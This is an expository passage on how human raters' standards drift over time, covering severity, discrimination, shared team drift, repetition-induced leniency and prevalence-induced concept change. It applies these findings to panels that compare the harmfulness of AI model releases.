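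A rater who has grown unsure, or who wants to avoid arguments with a supervisor, may stop giving the highest and lowest scores. In the Rasch model, the outer thresholds then move apart while severity stays the same. A rater may also lose discrimination, meaning that their scores depend less on how good the essay is. The ordinary many-facet Rasch model cannot represent this because it assumes that all raters discriminate equally well. Other models can, by multiplying the log-odds by a number for each rater's discrimination.

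The table gives the average scores for three essays on the earlier four-point scale. The stricter rater's severity has risen by 0.5. For the rater who avoids the ends of the scale, the outer thresholds have moved from −1.5 and 1.5 to −2.5 and 2.5. For the less discriminating rater, every log-odds has halved.

| Essay | Original rater | Stricter | Avoids the ends | Half the discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
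| Strong (ability 2) | 3.54 | 3.34 | 3.27 | 3.29 |
| Average (ability 0) | 2.50 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Weak (ability −2) | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.73 | 1.71 |

The stricter rater lowers every score but keeps the strong and weak essays about 2 points apart. The other two raters leave the average essay's score unchanged but reduce the gap to about 1.5 points. If a panel changed like either of these two, a weak release and a strong one would look more similar than they are. A developer who checked the panel only with average answers would not notice the change.

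The last two columns are nearly identical, but the two raters are not equally reliable. The rater who avoids the ends of the scale gives the strong essay a 1 or a 2 8 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the less discriminating rater. A researcher has to look at individual scores as well as averages to tell the two raters apart.

Park used simulations to test which kind of change reduces accuracy more. Ten raters sorted essays into categories, and a statistical model combined their scores to estimate which category each essay belonged to. When six of the ten raters became one unit stricter, the share of essays in the right category fell only from 84 to 82 percent. It fell by about the same amount when they became more lenient, or when some became stricter and others more lenient. Discrimination, or how well raters tell good work from bad, mattered much more. When Park raised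 its average from 2 to 4, the share of correctly classified essays rose from 62 to 84 percent. This suggests that if raters lost half their discrimination, about 22 more essays in every 100 would end up in the wrong category. Park concluded that exam boards should spend less effort on training raters to be equally severe and more on improving their discrimination.

Changes in severity matter more to anyone who uses raw scores, such as a developer who reports a panel's plain average, because those scores are not corrected for how strict each rater is. Park's model estimates each rater's strictness and accounts for it when classifying the essays, so most of the change in severity does no harm. Lost discrimination cannot be corrected in the same way, because the raters' scores then contain less information about the essays. Severity also changed less, moving by one unit in six raters, whereas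 discrimination moved by two units in nearly all of them. Wind (2018), in *Examining the Impacts of Rater Effects in Performance Assessments*, found that severity and a preference for the middle of the scale both substantially affected estimates of students' achievement and decisions about them.

Discrimination is also harder to measure. Park analysed 12 months of scores from 18 raters on a high school writing test. One model showed the raters' discrimination rising steadily, while two others, fitted to the same scores, showed no trend. Park suspected that those two were inaccurate because most essays fell into the middle two categories. Ratings of recent AI releases could have a similar problem if nearly all the answers are decent.

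### Two studies over several years

Two studies that followed raters for about two years or more reached very different conclusions. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, studied ratings of lessons by 458 middle school teachers over two years. Observers' severity drifted a great deal in their first days on the job, so replacing raters introduces drift that is easy to miss. The drift continued for nearly two years, and the observers did not converge on a common standard.

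Palermo, Bunch and Ridge followed a US school test used in several states through three rounds of scoring from 2016 to 2018. They compared raters' scores with experts' scores for the same responses, then estimated how much drift had changed students' results. The cumulative effect was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide, according to Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019). All three researchers worked for Measurement Incorporated, which scores tests and so had an interest in the result.

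Part of the gap comes from what each study measured. Casabianca and colleagues reported changes in the observers, whereas the one-point figure describes students' total scores. People marked only some of the items on the school test. If essays counted for a tenth of the total, raters could inflate essay scores by 5 percent and raise the total by only half a percent. The results for individual subjects show that raters did become slightly stricter on short English answers and moderately more lenient on some essay traits. In a panel that rates AI values, human judgments usually make up the whole score, so rater drift affects it in full.

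Differences in training may explain some of the remaining gap between classroom observers and raters of short written answers. White's *What is in a Score?* describes classroom observation systems as including training, monitoring and a rubric, which is a written guide to the scores. But a company may be able to control the scoring of short written answers more tightly. Palermo reports that raters for a test in spring 2017 studied a rubric written for the particular question or type of writing, then studied sample answers for each score, and then practised with feedback. To qualify, they had to match the experts' scores on at least seven responses in a set of ten, and they failed the set if any score was off by two points.

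Monitoring continued after the raters began scoring. Five percent of the responses they scored already had an expert score, and the raters could not tell which ones. A second rater independently scored 15 percent of the responses. When the results looked suspicious, a supervisor checked more of the rater's work and gave feedback. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains that scoring organizations may also retrain raters, rescore their work or dismiss them. These organizations also commonly rescore papers from earlier occasions, according to Donoghue and Sgammato's *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Scores can therefore stay stable over the years even if the raters would have drifted without these checks.

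Checking whether raters agree with each other is a weaker test than this comparison with experts. White reanalysed data from the same classroom project and found that much of the raters' error was systematic, and that agreement checks missed part of it. If two observers both score lively classrooms too generously, they will agree, and the check won't detect their error.

The kind of judgment probably matters as well. The school test offers some evidence, because the same company scored all its subjects during the same years. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable, scoring of short English answers drifted slightly, and essay scoring changed the most. Training and monitoring may have differed somewhat between subjects, but one would expect this order if drift grows with how much judgment the rater has to supply. A mathematics rubric can list the steps a solution must contain, whereas an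 observer rating a teacher's regard for students' perspectives has to decide what counts as regard in a lesson that no rubric describes in advance.

At least one study seems to be an exception. In *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, practitioners rated how well children and adolescents were functioning at home, at school and elsewhere, and later took a test to renew their certification. Their scores correlated almost perfectly with the reference scores at the start, and still correlated at 0.91 or higher on every subscale after three years. These are also complicated judgments about people, so repeated certification may keep raters steady even when a task leaves much to their judgment. But correlations, like the consistency form of the ICC, ignore a uniform shift in severity, so the practitioners may have become stricter or more lenient. Only 193 of the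 original 315 had results for the third year, and those who left may have drifted more.

Rating AI values can resemble either scoring a school test or observing a classroom. Deciding whether an answer gives instructions for a prohibited activity is much like scoring a short answer, because a developer can write down what counts and have experts label examples. Most tasks that developers give to panels leave more to the rater's judgment, as did the loosely defined scales in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* and PluriHarms. Judging whether an answer respects a user's choices is much like observing a classroom, so the classroom study is the better guide to what would happen to an unmonitored panel.

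A developer could make the task more like the school test, for instance by ruling that an answer loses two points if it recommends an option the user has already rejected. Raters would probably drift less under such a rule, but they would also have less say in what respect for a user's choices means, and the developer would be measuring compliance with its own rubric. Monitoring has a similar drawback. Retraining makes sense for a rater of mathematics answers who departs from the expert score, because that rater has usually made a mistake. But retraining a panel member who departs from the developer's view of an acceptable nudge could remove the independent judgment that the developer recruited the panel to provide.

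## How whole teams drift while still agreeing

Agreement checks compare raters with one another at one point in time. If all the raters become more lenient together, the checks give the same result as before. In this invented example, Mira and Tom score the same four stored answers in 2024 and again in 2026:

| Answer | Mira, 2024 | Tom, 2024 | Mira, 2026 | Tom, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
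| 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Average | 6.25 | 6.25 | 7.25 | 7.25 |

Each year the raters give two of the answers identical scores and differ by one point on the other two. The consistency ICC is 0.91 in both years, but every score is one point higher in the second. The rise can be identified as drift only because the raters scored the same answers twice. If the answers had come from two different releases, it could have been mistaken for an improvement in the model.

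The reason is that a rater's severity has two parts:

severity of one rater = severity the team shares + that rater's own difference from the team

Subtracting Tom's score from Mira's cancels the shared part, so their agreement depends only on their individual differences and on noise. The panel's average depends mostly on the shared part. Suppose 100 raters' scores each shift over two years, independently and in either direction, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Agreement falls, but the shifts nearly cancel, so the average typically moves by only 0.06 points. If all 100 instead shift 0.6 points in the same direction, agreement stays the same and the average moves by 0.6 points.

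Discussion can shift a whole team's standards through a series of small, reasonable decisions. For example, a team judging whether an AI's answers manipulate users might decide in January that a mild nudge toward one option is acceptable. In April it sees a slightly stronger nudge and accepts that too, because the case is so close to January's. By December it accepts answers it would have rejected in January, even though nobody disagreed much at any meeting.

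Research teams often use regular discussion to prevent drift. For *Informing Intervention*, a study of educational goals written for autistic students, the researchers met weekly to refine their categories and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. To minimize drift, they also measured their agreement every week or two, and it stayed between 81 and 90 percent. These checks would probably have caught one person who started to code differently from the rest, but they could not have caught a change the whole team had adopted in a meeting.

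### Observers with the same definitions

Psychologists ran into this problem in the early 1970s, when research on behaviour therapy relied on students to record what children did in classrooms. The students used written definitions of behaviours such as leaving a chair or making a noise without permission. *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, a 1970s master's thesis by Wildman, quotes a 1973 report by O'Leary and Kent on groups of such observers. Members of a group could agree well with one another while the groups differed significantly. If one group had observed treated children and another untreated ones, the difference between the groups would have been large enough to distort the apparent effect of the treatment. O'Leary and Kent saw no way to correct each group's ratings with a fixed formula, because the difference was unstable. The same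 distortion could occur when a developer has one panel rate release A and another rate release B.

Wildman trained 16 students to code nine kinds of disruptive behaviour. Four pairs learned from a graduate student, whose own ratings served as the standard. The other four pairs had the same written definitions but had to work out for themselves how to apply them. All eight pairs practised for seven hours on the same videotapes of nursery-school children and then rated six more tapes. Agreement averaged 66 percent in both groups, but the students with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour. The two groups were applying the definitions differently, and nobody could have detected this from the agreement figures.

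Agreement was also higher within pairs (70 percent) than between pairs who had received the same kind of training (62 percent), so even two people may develop their own shared reading of the code. Over the six days of rating, agreement rose from 61 to 69 percent, which a supervisor would have welcomed. The experiment is evidence that equally consistent teams can have different standards, which the argument about drift requires. But Wildman compared groups that had learned the code in different ways and did not measure whether either group's standard moved after training, so the experiment is not evidence of drift itself.

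Observers may also adapt to the person who checks them. In an experiment by Romanczyk, Kent, Diament and O'Leary that Wildman describes, observers agreed much more with an assessor when they knew who it was. They seemed to adopt that assessor's interpretation of some categories. A panel could do the same with a supervisor who reviews its work. If the supervisor's interpretation changed over the years, the panel's might follow, and their agreement would stay high.

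Drift by individuals is easier to see because it lowers agreement. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained 18 students to code videotapes of mothers and children until they matched reference codings at least 70 percent of the time on two consecutive days. Their agreement with the reference fell by an average of 16 percent as soon as training ended, then stayed fairly steady. It fell even among students who knew that the researchers would later check a random fifth of their work. Students who expected checks only on days announced in advance did better on those days than on the days around them.

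The drop can be much larger. Reid and DeMaster, in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, told one pair of observers that nobody could check their accuracy any more. The pair's agreement fell from 82 percent on the last day of training to 27 percent on the next day of observation. Two other pairs, who expected announced checks, averaged 76 and 72 percent agreement on the two check days and between 57 and 66 percent on the rest. These four observers happened to attend a psychology lecture that described an earlier experiment on observer drift. Their agreement returned almost to its training level that day and dropped again the next. Three pairs are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but the pattern on check days matches what Taplin and Reid found.

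Two graduate students produced the reference codings in Taplin and Reid's experiment by coding each segment separately, then replaying the tape until they agreed. Each student also trained a third of the observers, and a professor trained the remaining third. The professor's observers matched the reference less well. Taplin and Reid were testing whether a trainer's status matters, and they report this result as part of that test. But the professor had not helped to produce the reference, so these observers may have learned a slightly different reading of the code. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from an effect of status. The same doubt applies to any panel that a developer trains to match experts' scores, because a low match may reflect an unusual trainer or an unusual group of experts.

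Kazdin (1977), in *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment*, reviewed the evidence on what influences agreement between observers. He argued that an agreement figure can be trusted only if researchers have removed the biases that can distort it, whichever formula they use. He listed observer drift among these biases, along with observers' awareness of being checked, the complexity of the coding system, and the expectations and feedback that observers receive.

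### Clinicians and patients in a trial

In a trial of a treatment for depression or schizophrenia, a clinician typically interviews each patient several times over weeks or months and scores the symptoms. Both the patient's and the clinician's standards can change during that time. After treatment, the patient may describe the same feeling of guilt in milder words. The clinician, having interviewed many severely ill people, may give the same words a lower score.

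The final scores do not show which of the two has happened. Bulteau and colleagues describe an analysis of depression studies with 3,509 participants, in which four common rating scales did not measure the same thing in the same way over time. They suggest that patients had come to understand depression differently. But clinicians fill in some of these scales, including the widely used Hamilton scale, so changes in their judgments could also have contributed to the result.

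A recorded interview can separate changes in the clinician's scoring from changes in the patient, because the patient's words in it stay the same. Suppose a clinician scores a patient at 24 in January and 18 in December, on a scale where higher scores mean worse depression. In December the clinician also rescores a recording of the January interview and gives it 22 instead of 24, so 2 of the 6 points of apparent improvement come from the clinician. The other 4 come from the patient, who may have recovered, changed standards, or both. In practice the clinician would have to rescore many recordings, because a 2-point difference on one could be noise.

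Rescoring old recordings misses drift in how a clinician conducts interviews. A clinician who has grown tired of the interview may ask fewer follow-up questions by December, and so hear about fewer symptoms. The same clinician may still score a January recording exactly as before, because it contains the questions asked in January. To find this change, somebody would have to compare the clinician's January interviews with the December ones.

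Trials can also require clinicians to recertify periodically by showing that their scores still match a reference, as the practitioners who rated children's functioning had to do. But the observer experiments suggest that people work more carefully when they know somebody is testing them. If clinicians do too, passing a recertification test is weak evidence about how they score patients the rest of the time. AI developers can more easily test raters without their knowing, because a panel member has no obvious way to tell an old AI answer from a new one, whereas a clinician can tell a recording from a patient.

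Some trials replace the clinicians at each hospital with a small team of remote raters, who interview patients from every site by telephone or video and apply one standard to all of them. The trial can also hide from these raters whether a patient is starting or finishing treatment, so that they don't lower a score merely because they expect the patient to have improved. Using a remote team does not protect against drift that the whole team shares. A few people who train together and discuss hard cases could easily drift in the same direction, and good agreement among them would not be evidence against this.

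Shared drift does less damage in a randomized trial than in a comparison of AI releases. Suppose lower scores mean improvement, and the team scores everyone 2 points lower by the end of the trial. Treated patients who improved by 6 points appear to have improved by 8, and placebo patients who improved by 3 appear to have improved by 5. The difference between the groups is still 3, as long as the raters don't know who received the treatment. A developer who compares a 2024 average with a 2026 average has no equivalent of a placebo group, so the measured change is off by the full 2 points.

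### Asking patients to rate the past again

Researchers often use the then-test when they suspect that patients' standards have changed. Patients rate their state before treatment begins. After treatment, they rate their current state and then re-rate their earlier one. They presumably apply the same standard to both of these later ratings, so the difference between them is the improvement as patients now see it. The difference between the original and new ratings of their earlier state is an estimate of recalibration, the change in their standards.

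*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Marmura, Getgood and Bryant, 2026) used the then-test with 171 people who had surgery to reconstruct a knee ligament. On a symptom scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), patients averaged 64.4 before the operation and 79.3 a year after it, an improvement of about 15 points. But when they looked back a year after surgery, they rated how their knee had been before the operation at an average of only 49.2. By their new standard, they had improved by about 30 points, twice as much.

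Across the six scales in the study, patients rated their earlier state between 3 and 18 points lower in retrospect, on average. The smallest average shift, for sport after one year, was not statistically significant, but 32 percent of patients rated their earlier state on that scale more than 10 points lower than they originally had, and 27 percent rated it more than 10 points higher. A developer who looked only at a panel's average could miss changes like these in its members.

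The usual objection to the then-test is that faulty memory can distort the results. A patient who has recovered may remember the knee as worse than it was, even if their standards haven't changed. Marmura and colleagues concede that their figures probably mix memory errors with changes in standards, and that no valid method exists to separate them. To allow for faulty memory, they counted only shifts of at least 10 points as meaningful. This threshold excludes small random memory errors, but not a general tendency to remember an injury as worse than it was.

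They have some evidence that memory is not the main cause. In earlier interviews, their team showed patients the original and later ratings. The patients explained how the injury and recovery had changed what they compared themselves with. They did not generally accept the original ratings as the truth or blame their memory. This supports a real change of standard, though people who see two conflicting numbers may also come up with a reason on the spot.

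In *Impact of Response Shift on Time to Deterioration in Quality of Life*, Hamidou, Dabakuyo-Yonli and colleagues (2014) followed 381 women with confirmed or suspected breast cancer and gave them the then-test twice, each time asking them to re-rate their initial quality of life. On a body image scale from 0 to 100, the women's original average was 90.2. At the end of their first hospital stay, they re-rated that initial state only 0.3 points lower. Three months later they put it 6.4 points lower. The initial state could not have changed between the two re-ratings, so either the women's standard or their memory had changed.

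Results differed on other scales. The women re-rated their initial emotional state 6.0 points higher at the end of the hospital stay and 6.8 points higher three months later. If gradual forgetting were the only cause, we would expect the second gap to be clearly larger than the first.

Using retrospective ratings instead of original ones can change a study's conclusions a good deal. Hamidou and colleagues also estimated how long it took for half of the women to report a meaningful decline in body image. The estimate was 3.3 months with the original ratings and 6.2 months with the retrospective ratings, which they used to allow for recalibration.

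When a panel re-rates stored AI answers, memory could hide drift. A member who remembers giving an answer a 6 may repeat the 6 to be consistent, even though their standard has changed.

### Labelling at the same time

If people who work together come to share a standard, even temporarily, they should agree most when they judge the same thing at the same time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern of this kind. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The software recorded when each student labelled each tweet.

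| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

This version of kappa assumes all the labels are equally likely by chance. With five labels, two students gave the same label about 98 percent of the time at the highest value and about 72 percent at the lowest. The students' speed and the length of the tweets made almost no difference. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet together are in a similar state of mind, read borderline cases similarly, and have no other work in between to shift their criteria.

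The students labelled the tweets in seven main batches, and kappa fell from 0.92 in the first to 0.60 in the last. The average gap in time was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, but other things had changed by then too. Two of the students were more often giving the same label many times in a row, a possible sign of inattention, and the end of the semester was near. Tiredness could therefore explain much of the decline. Abdulmumin and colleagues expect that the students would agree much better on the same tweets with a better schedule, but they did not test this by having the students label the tweets again.

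Despite its title, the study measures agreement, not accuracy, because the researchers had no independent set of correct labels. A kappa of 0.98 seems suspiciously high for this task, since Abdulmumin and colleagues consider the line between negative and neutral tweets ambiguous. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but three people who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting in the same room, and we can't tell from the recorded times whether they talked.

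Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within a limited period. This would probably also raise agreement on a panel that rates AI values, but it could hide drift. Suppose a panel becomes steadily more lenient over six weeks. If its members rate each answer on different days, part of the change appears as disagreement, which gives the developer a warning. If they all rate each answer on the same day, they agree throughout, and the release they rate last gets the highest scores.

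## How repeated exposure changes what raters call harmful

All the members of a panel read much the same answers, so if reading them changes one person's standards, it may change everyone's in the same direction. Psychologists have found two opposing effects of this kind. People who keep encountering wrongdoing may react to it less strongly (desensitization) and then condemn it less. But when wrongdoing becomes rare, people may start to count milder cases as wrong that they used to let pass. A panel could experience both effects, because its members read many harmful answers over the years, while each new model release may produce fewer of them.

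### Seeing the same wrongdoing again

In *Misinformation and Morality* (2019), Effron and Raj tested whether people object less to a false headline they have seen before. In their first experiment, 138 Americans saw six fake political headlines four times each while rating them for qualities such as how funny they were. The researchers then told them that every headline in the next part was false. Participants rated how wrong it would be to publish each of the six, along with six new ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated publishing the familiar headlines about four points less wrong.

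Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, studied repeated exposure over 15 days rather than in a single session. They sent five headlines a day to 607 people's phones. Some were false reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and people received these between one and 15 times. On day 16, participants rated eight wrongdoings they had read about and eight new ones.

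| Experiment | People | Earlier exposures | Time since exposure | New items | Repeated items | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effron and Raj, 1 | 138 | 4 | Minutes | 70.4 | 66.4 | 0.26 |
| Effron and Raj, 2 | 796 | 1 | Minutes | 77.1 | 75.7 | 0.15 |
| Effron and Raj, 4 | 296 | 4 | Minutes | 57.4 | 52.8 | 0.28 |
| Pillai and colleagues | 607 | 1 to 15 | A day or more | 80.9 | 79.4 | 0.12 |

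The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.12 means about 55 percent of people were more lenient toward the repeated items and 45 percent were stricter. At 0.28, the split is about 61 to 39.

These effects are small. On the ten-point scale used for releases A and B, the shift in the texting experiment would be about 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the 0.6 that the developer hoped to announce. But the shift lasted at least overnight, despite the distractions of ordinary life. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) also reports the effect across seven experiments with 3,301 people, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one set of headlines.

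People generally became more lenient with more repetition, but each additional repetition in the texting experiment had a smaller effect than the one before, according to Vanderbilt University (2023), where two of the researchers worked. In one of Effron's experiments, judgments softened between the first and second encounter and then stayed about the same up to the sixth. Much of the softening in a panel member's judgments might therefore happen early.

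Anger tends to make moral judgments harsher, and Pillai and colleagues attribute people's leniency toward repeated wrongdoing mainly to reduced anger. Disbelief does not explain the leniency, because repetition made the reports in the texting experiment seem truer. The headline experiments leave more room for other explanations. In their fourth experiment, Effron and Raj did not tell people that the headlines were false, and repetition also made the headlines seem more accurate, likeable and popular. Adjusting for all three reduced the difference in condemnation from 4.6 points to 2.0.

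Asking raters to think harder may weaken the effect of repetition, but the evidence is inconclusive. In Effron and Raj's third experiment, with 761 people, half had to type two reasons before judging each headline and the other half answered by instinct. Repetition lowered condemnation by 1.4 points among those who gave reasons and by 2.8 points among the others. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis, but it was significant when the researchers excluded headlines that participants had mistaken for true.

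These experiments measure how people become more lenient about a particular report, which is an important limit for a panel that rates AI answers. Participants rated repeated and new items on the same day, and the researchers compared the two averages. If two weeks of reading about corporate misconduct had made people more lenient about corporate misconduct in general, both averages would have fallen together and the comparison would not have revealed the change. Leniency about a particular report matters when a developer shows raters the same stored answer every year. But a new release produces new answers, and for those the developer needs to know whether people become more lenient about a whole kind of harm.

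### Getting used to a kind of harm

Research on hate speech addresses that question more directly. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,007 and 682 people in Poland. In the larger sample, adults who encountered hate speech more often were less sensitive to offensive language, and lower sensitivity was associated with greater prejudice.

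A survey can't settle whether exposure makes hate speech seem less offensive, because prejudiced people may find it less offensive to begin with and spend more time where others post it. An experiment can, so Soral and colleagues also ran one with 76 people. According to the International Business Times, university students read five pages from discussion forums, supposedly to judge how attractive and readable the pages were. But if the researchers split the 76 people evenly into two groups, they could reliably detect only a large difference, of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. The sessions were also short, whereas a panel member's exposure lasts for years.

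In *Media of Contempt*, a later and longer survey, Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020) asked 1,060 Polish adults where they got their information and questioned 628 of them again six months later. Frequent social media users regarded anti-Muslim hate speech as more normal than people who relied on traditional media did. This is again a correlation, and people who think others accept hate speech may still find it harmful themselves. But that belief could influence a rater told to flag whatever "most people" would find offensive.

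Desensitization may be reversible. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* cites recent evidence that empathy-building exercises can make people sensitive to hate speech again and less willing to support its use. A developer who tried this with a panel of raters would have to be careful, since the exercises could also raise sensitivity above its original level.

### When harmful cases become rare

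*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on the effect that makes people stricter. In the one most like rating AI answers, 84 Harvard students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that supposedly relieved itching but really caused it.

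For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the rest, the share was a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4 percent. Levari and colleagues compared decisions on the first 48 proposals with those on the last 48. Students who saw unethical proposals become rare rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the start, while the other students treated ambiguous proposals the same way both times.

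The researchers found the same pattern with 48 students who judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. After the share of threatening faces fell from 50 to 6 percent, they began to see a threat in faces they had earlier considered harmless. Most of the experiments used dots that ranged from purple to blue, and when blue dots became rare, people called more of the purplish ones blue. When blue dots instead went from rare to common, people called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

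With the dots, Levari and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the shift:

| What the researchers changed | Students in the experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warned people that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | The category still widened |
| Told people to judge a dot the same way if it came back | 91 (with the next row) | It widened somewhat more |
| Gave the same instruction and offered $10 to the five most consistent people | 91 (with the row above) | It widened about 30 percent less |
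| Made blue dots rare suddenly | 37 | It widened about as much as with a gradual change |

The 30 percent figure is only a rough measure because it comes from comparing coefficients in the researchers' statistical model. Still, simply telling raters to be consistent does not look like a promising remedy. The researchers did not test warnings or payment with faces or research proposals. People might find a moral standard easier to hold on to than a shade of blue because they can put it into words, or harder because they have less to compare a case with.

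Levari and colleagues describe the result as a change of concept, but approvals and rejections alone cannot show that. A student who rejects the itching-plant proposal at the end may have changed their idea of unethical research (reconceptualization), or may have kept the same idea and moved the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable (recalibration).

Later studies have replicated the basic finding with dots, but only under certain conditions. Results from other extensions are less clear. Devine and colleagues (2022) looked for a similar effect in young women's judgments of body size. In *Report #11*, a review and replication of that study, Svoboda and Metskas (2024) note that two of the study's hypotheses had non-significant results and that the original paper should have discussed what these meant for its overall claims.

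### Why baggage screeners do the opposite

Research on visual search has long suggested that people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a simulated airport check, people missed a considerably larger proportion of guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 2 percent. They had become less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon. If raters of AI answers behave like these screeners, they will overlook a larger proportion of harmful answers as new models give fewer of them, and their ratings will exaggerate the improvement.

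Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback after every answer reversed the effect. They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged blue and purple dots twice, once with feedback and once without, and each time the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 percent. As blue dots became rare, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue if they had no feedback, but fewer if they had it. Their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed, so the shift came from a change in their cutoff for calling a dot blue.

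Some arithmetic makes the explanation easier to follow. Suppose a rater judges 100 answers and gets 20 percent of the harmful ones and 20 percent of the harmless ones wrong:

| | 50 of 100 answers harmful | 10 of 100 answers harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers missed | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 10 | 18 |
| Total flagged | 50 | 26 |

A rater without feedback sees only the bottom row. They notice they are flagging about half as many answers as before, wonder if they have become careless, and start to flag more. A rater with feedback also learns about their mistakes. Once harmful answers are rare, 18 of the 20 corrections are for flagging something harmless, so the rater becomes more cautious about flagging.

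Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 people who sorted rounded and bumpy shapes, and feedback again led people to narrow the category. Without feedback, the category widened only for people who had not yet done the part with feedback. The others seem to have kept the cautious cutoff they had just learned. This suggests that correcting a panel could influence its ratings for a while after the corrections stop, though the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts for days or months.

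This is the best available explanation of why the two lines of research disagree, but Levari was one of the researchers, so it is not an independent check on his earlier results. The feedback also depended on a boundary between blue and purple that the researchers had set at the middle of the range. To give raters similar feedback on respect for users' choices, the developer would have to decide where acceptable behavior ends.

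### What content moderators could add

Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, do much the same job as raters who flag harmful AI answers, and they do it for far longer than anyone in these experiments. But the results for volunteers may not apply to moderators. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a systematic review, reports that bystanders who often encounter hateful content tend to become desensitized and to intervene less. Unlike bystanders, who can scroll past a post, moderators have to reach a decision about it.

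Judging content might make people stricter. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* describes an experiment in which ordinary people evaluated hateful posts, much as moderators do. The researchers predicted that exposure to the posts would make participants less tolerant of them and more supportive of censorship, because the task draws attention to the problem. They cautioned that people who judge hate speech may react differently from its targets.

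Records of moderators' decisions would be useful evidence, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a moderator removes 12 percent of reported posts in the first month of work and 8 percent in the twelfth. Desensitization could explain the drop, but so could milder posts or a new policy that permits some insults the old one prohibited.

Timing helps to separate desensitization from the effect of a policy change. A policy change affects every moderator on the day it takes effect, however long they have been in the job. Desensitization should depend on how much each person has seen, so moderators who started in January should soften earlier than those who started in June. A stricter test would have new and experienced moderators judge the same posts on the same day, under the same policy. Any difference would then come from the moderators, but not necessarily from exposure, because people upset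 by the work may quit early and leave a more tolerant group behind.

A platform can use moderators' reports of their own reactions to decide where to look for desensitization, but not to determine whether the standard they apply has changed. A moderator who says violent posts no longer shock them may still apply a written rule exactly as before, and one who feels as shocked as ever may let more posts through without noticing.

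### How each effect would distort a comparison of releases

Suppose that a panel flags harmful answers, and that each release gives 1,000 answers. Release A gives 100 harmful answers and release B only 20, so the share falls from 10 to 2 percent. Each release also gives 150 borderline answers, such as jokes in poor taste or slightly reckless advice, and the panel never flags the remaining ones. Then:

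share flagged = share harmful × chance of flagging a harmful answer + share borderline × chance of flagging a borderline answer

In 2024 the panel flags 90 percent of the harmful answers and 10 percent of the borderline ones. For release A, that makes 90 + 15, or 105 answers. The result for release B depends on what has happened to the panel by 2026:

| Panel in 2026 | Harmful answers flagged (of 20) | Borderline answers flagged (of 150) | Total flagged | Change from release A |
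|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard | 18 | 15 | 33 | −69% |
| Wider category | 19 | 75 | 94 | −10% |
| Desensitized | 14 | 3 | 17 | −84% |

If the raters' category of harm has widened, the flagged share falls only from 10.5 to 9.4 percent, and the developer may conclude that two years of safety work achieved almost nothing, even though the model gives 80 percent fewer harmful answers. The desensitized panel makes the progress look greater than it was. If release B gave as many harmful and borderline answers as release A, this panel would flag 73 of them instead of 105, which would look like a 30 percent improvement even though the model had not improved.

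These numbers are invented, and going from flagging 10 percent of borderline answers to flagging 50 percent is a large jump. An increase to only 20 percent would hide about a fifth of the drop in flags. But when harmful answers are rare, widening can distort the flag count more than desensitization can. A desensitized panel can remove at most the 33 flags that remain for release B, while a panel with a wider category could flag up to 135 more borderline answers.

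The same panel could also become used to serious harm and more alert to minor faults. It might then flag 14 harmful answers and 19 borderline ones. The total of 33 would match that of an unchanged panel, even though these raters would miss three times as many harmful answers. Tired raters making random mistakes could produce the same pattern.

### Which effect is likely to win

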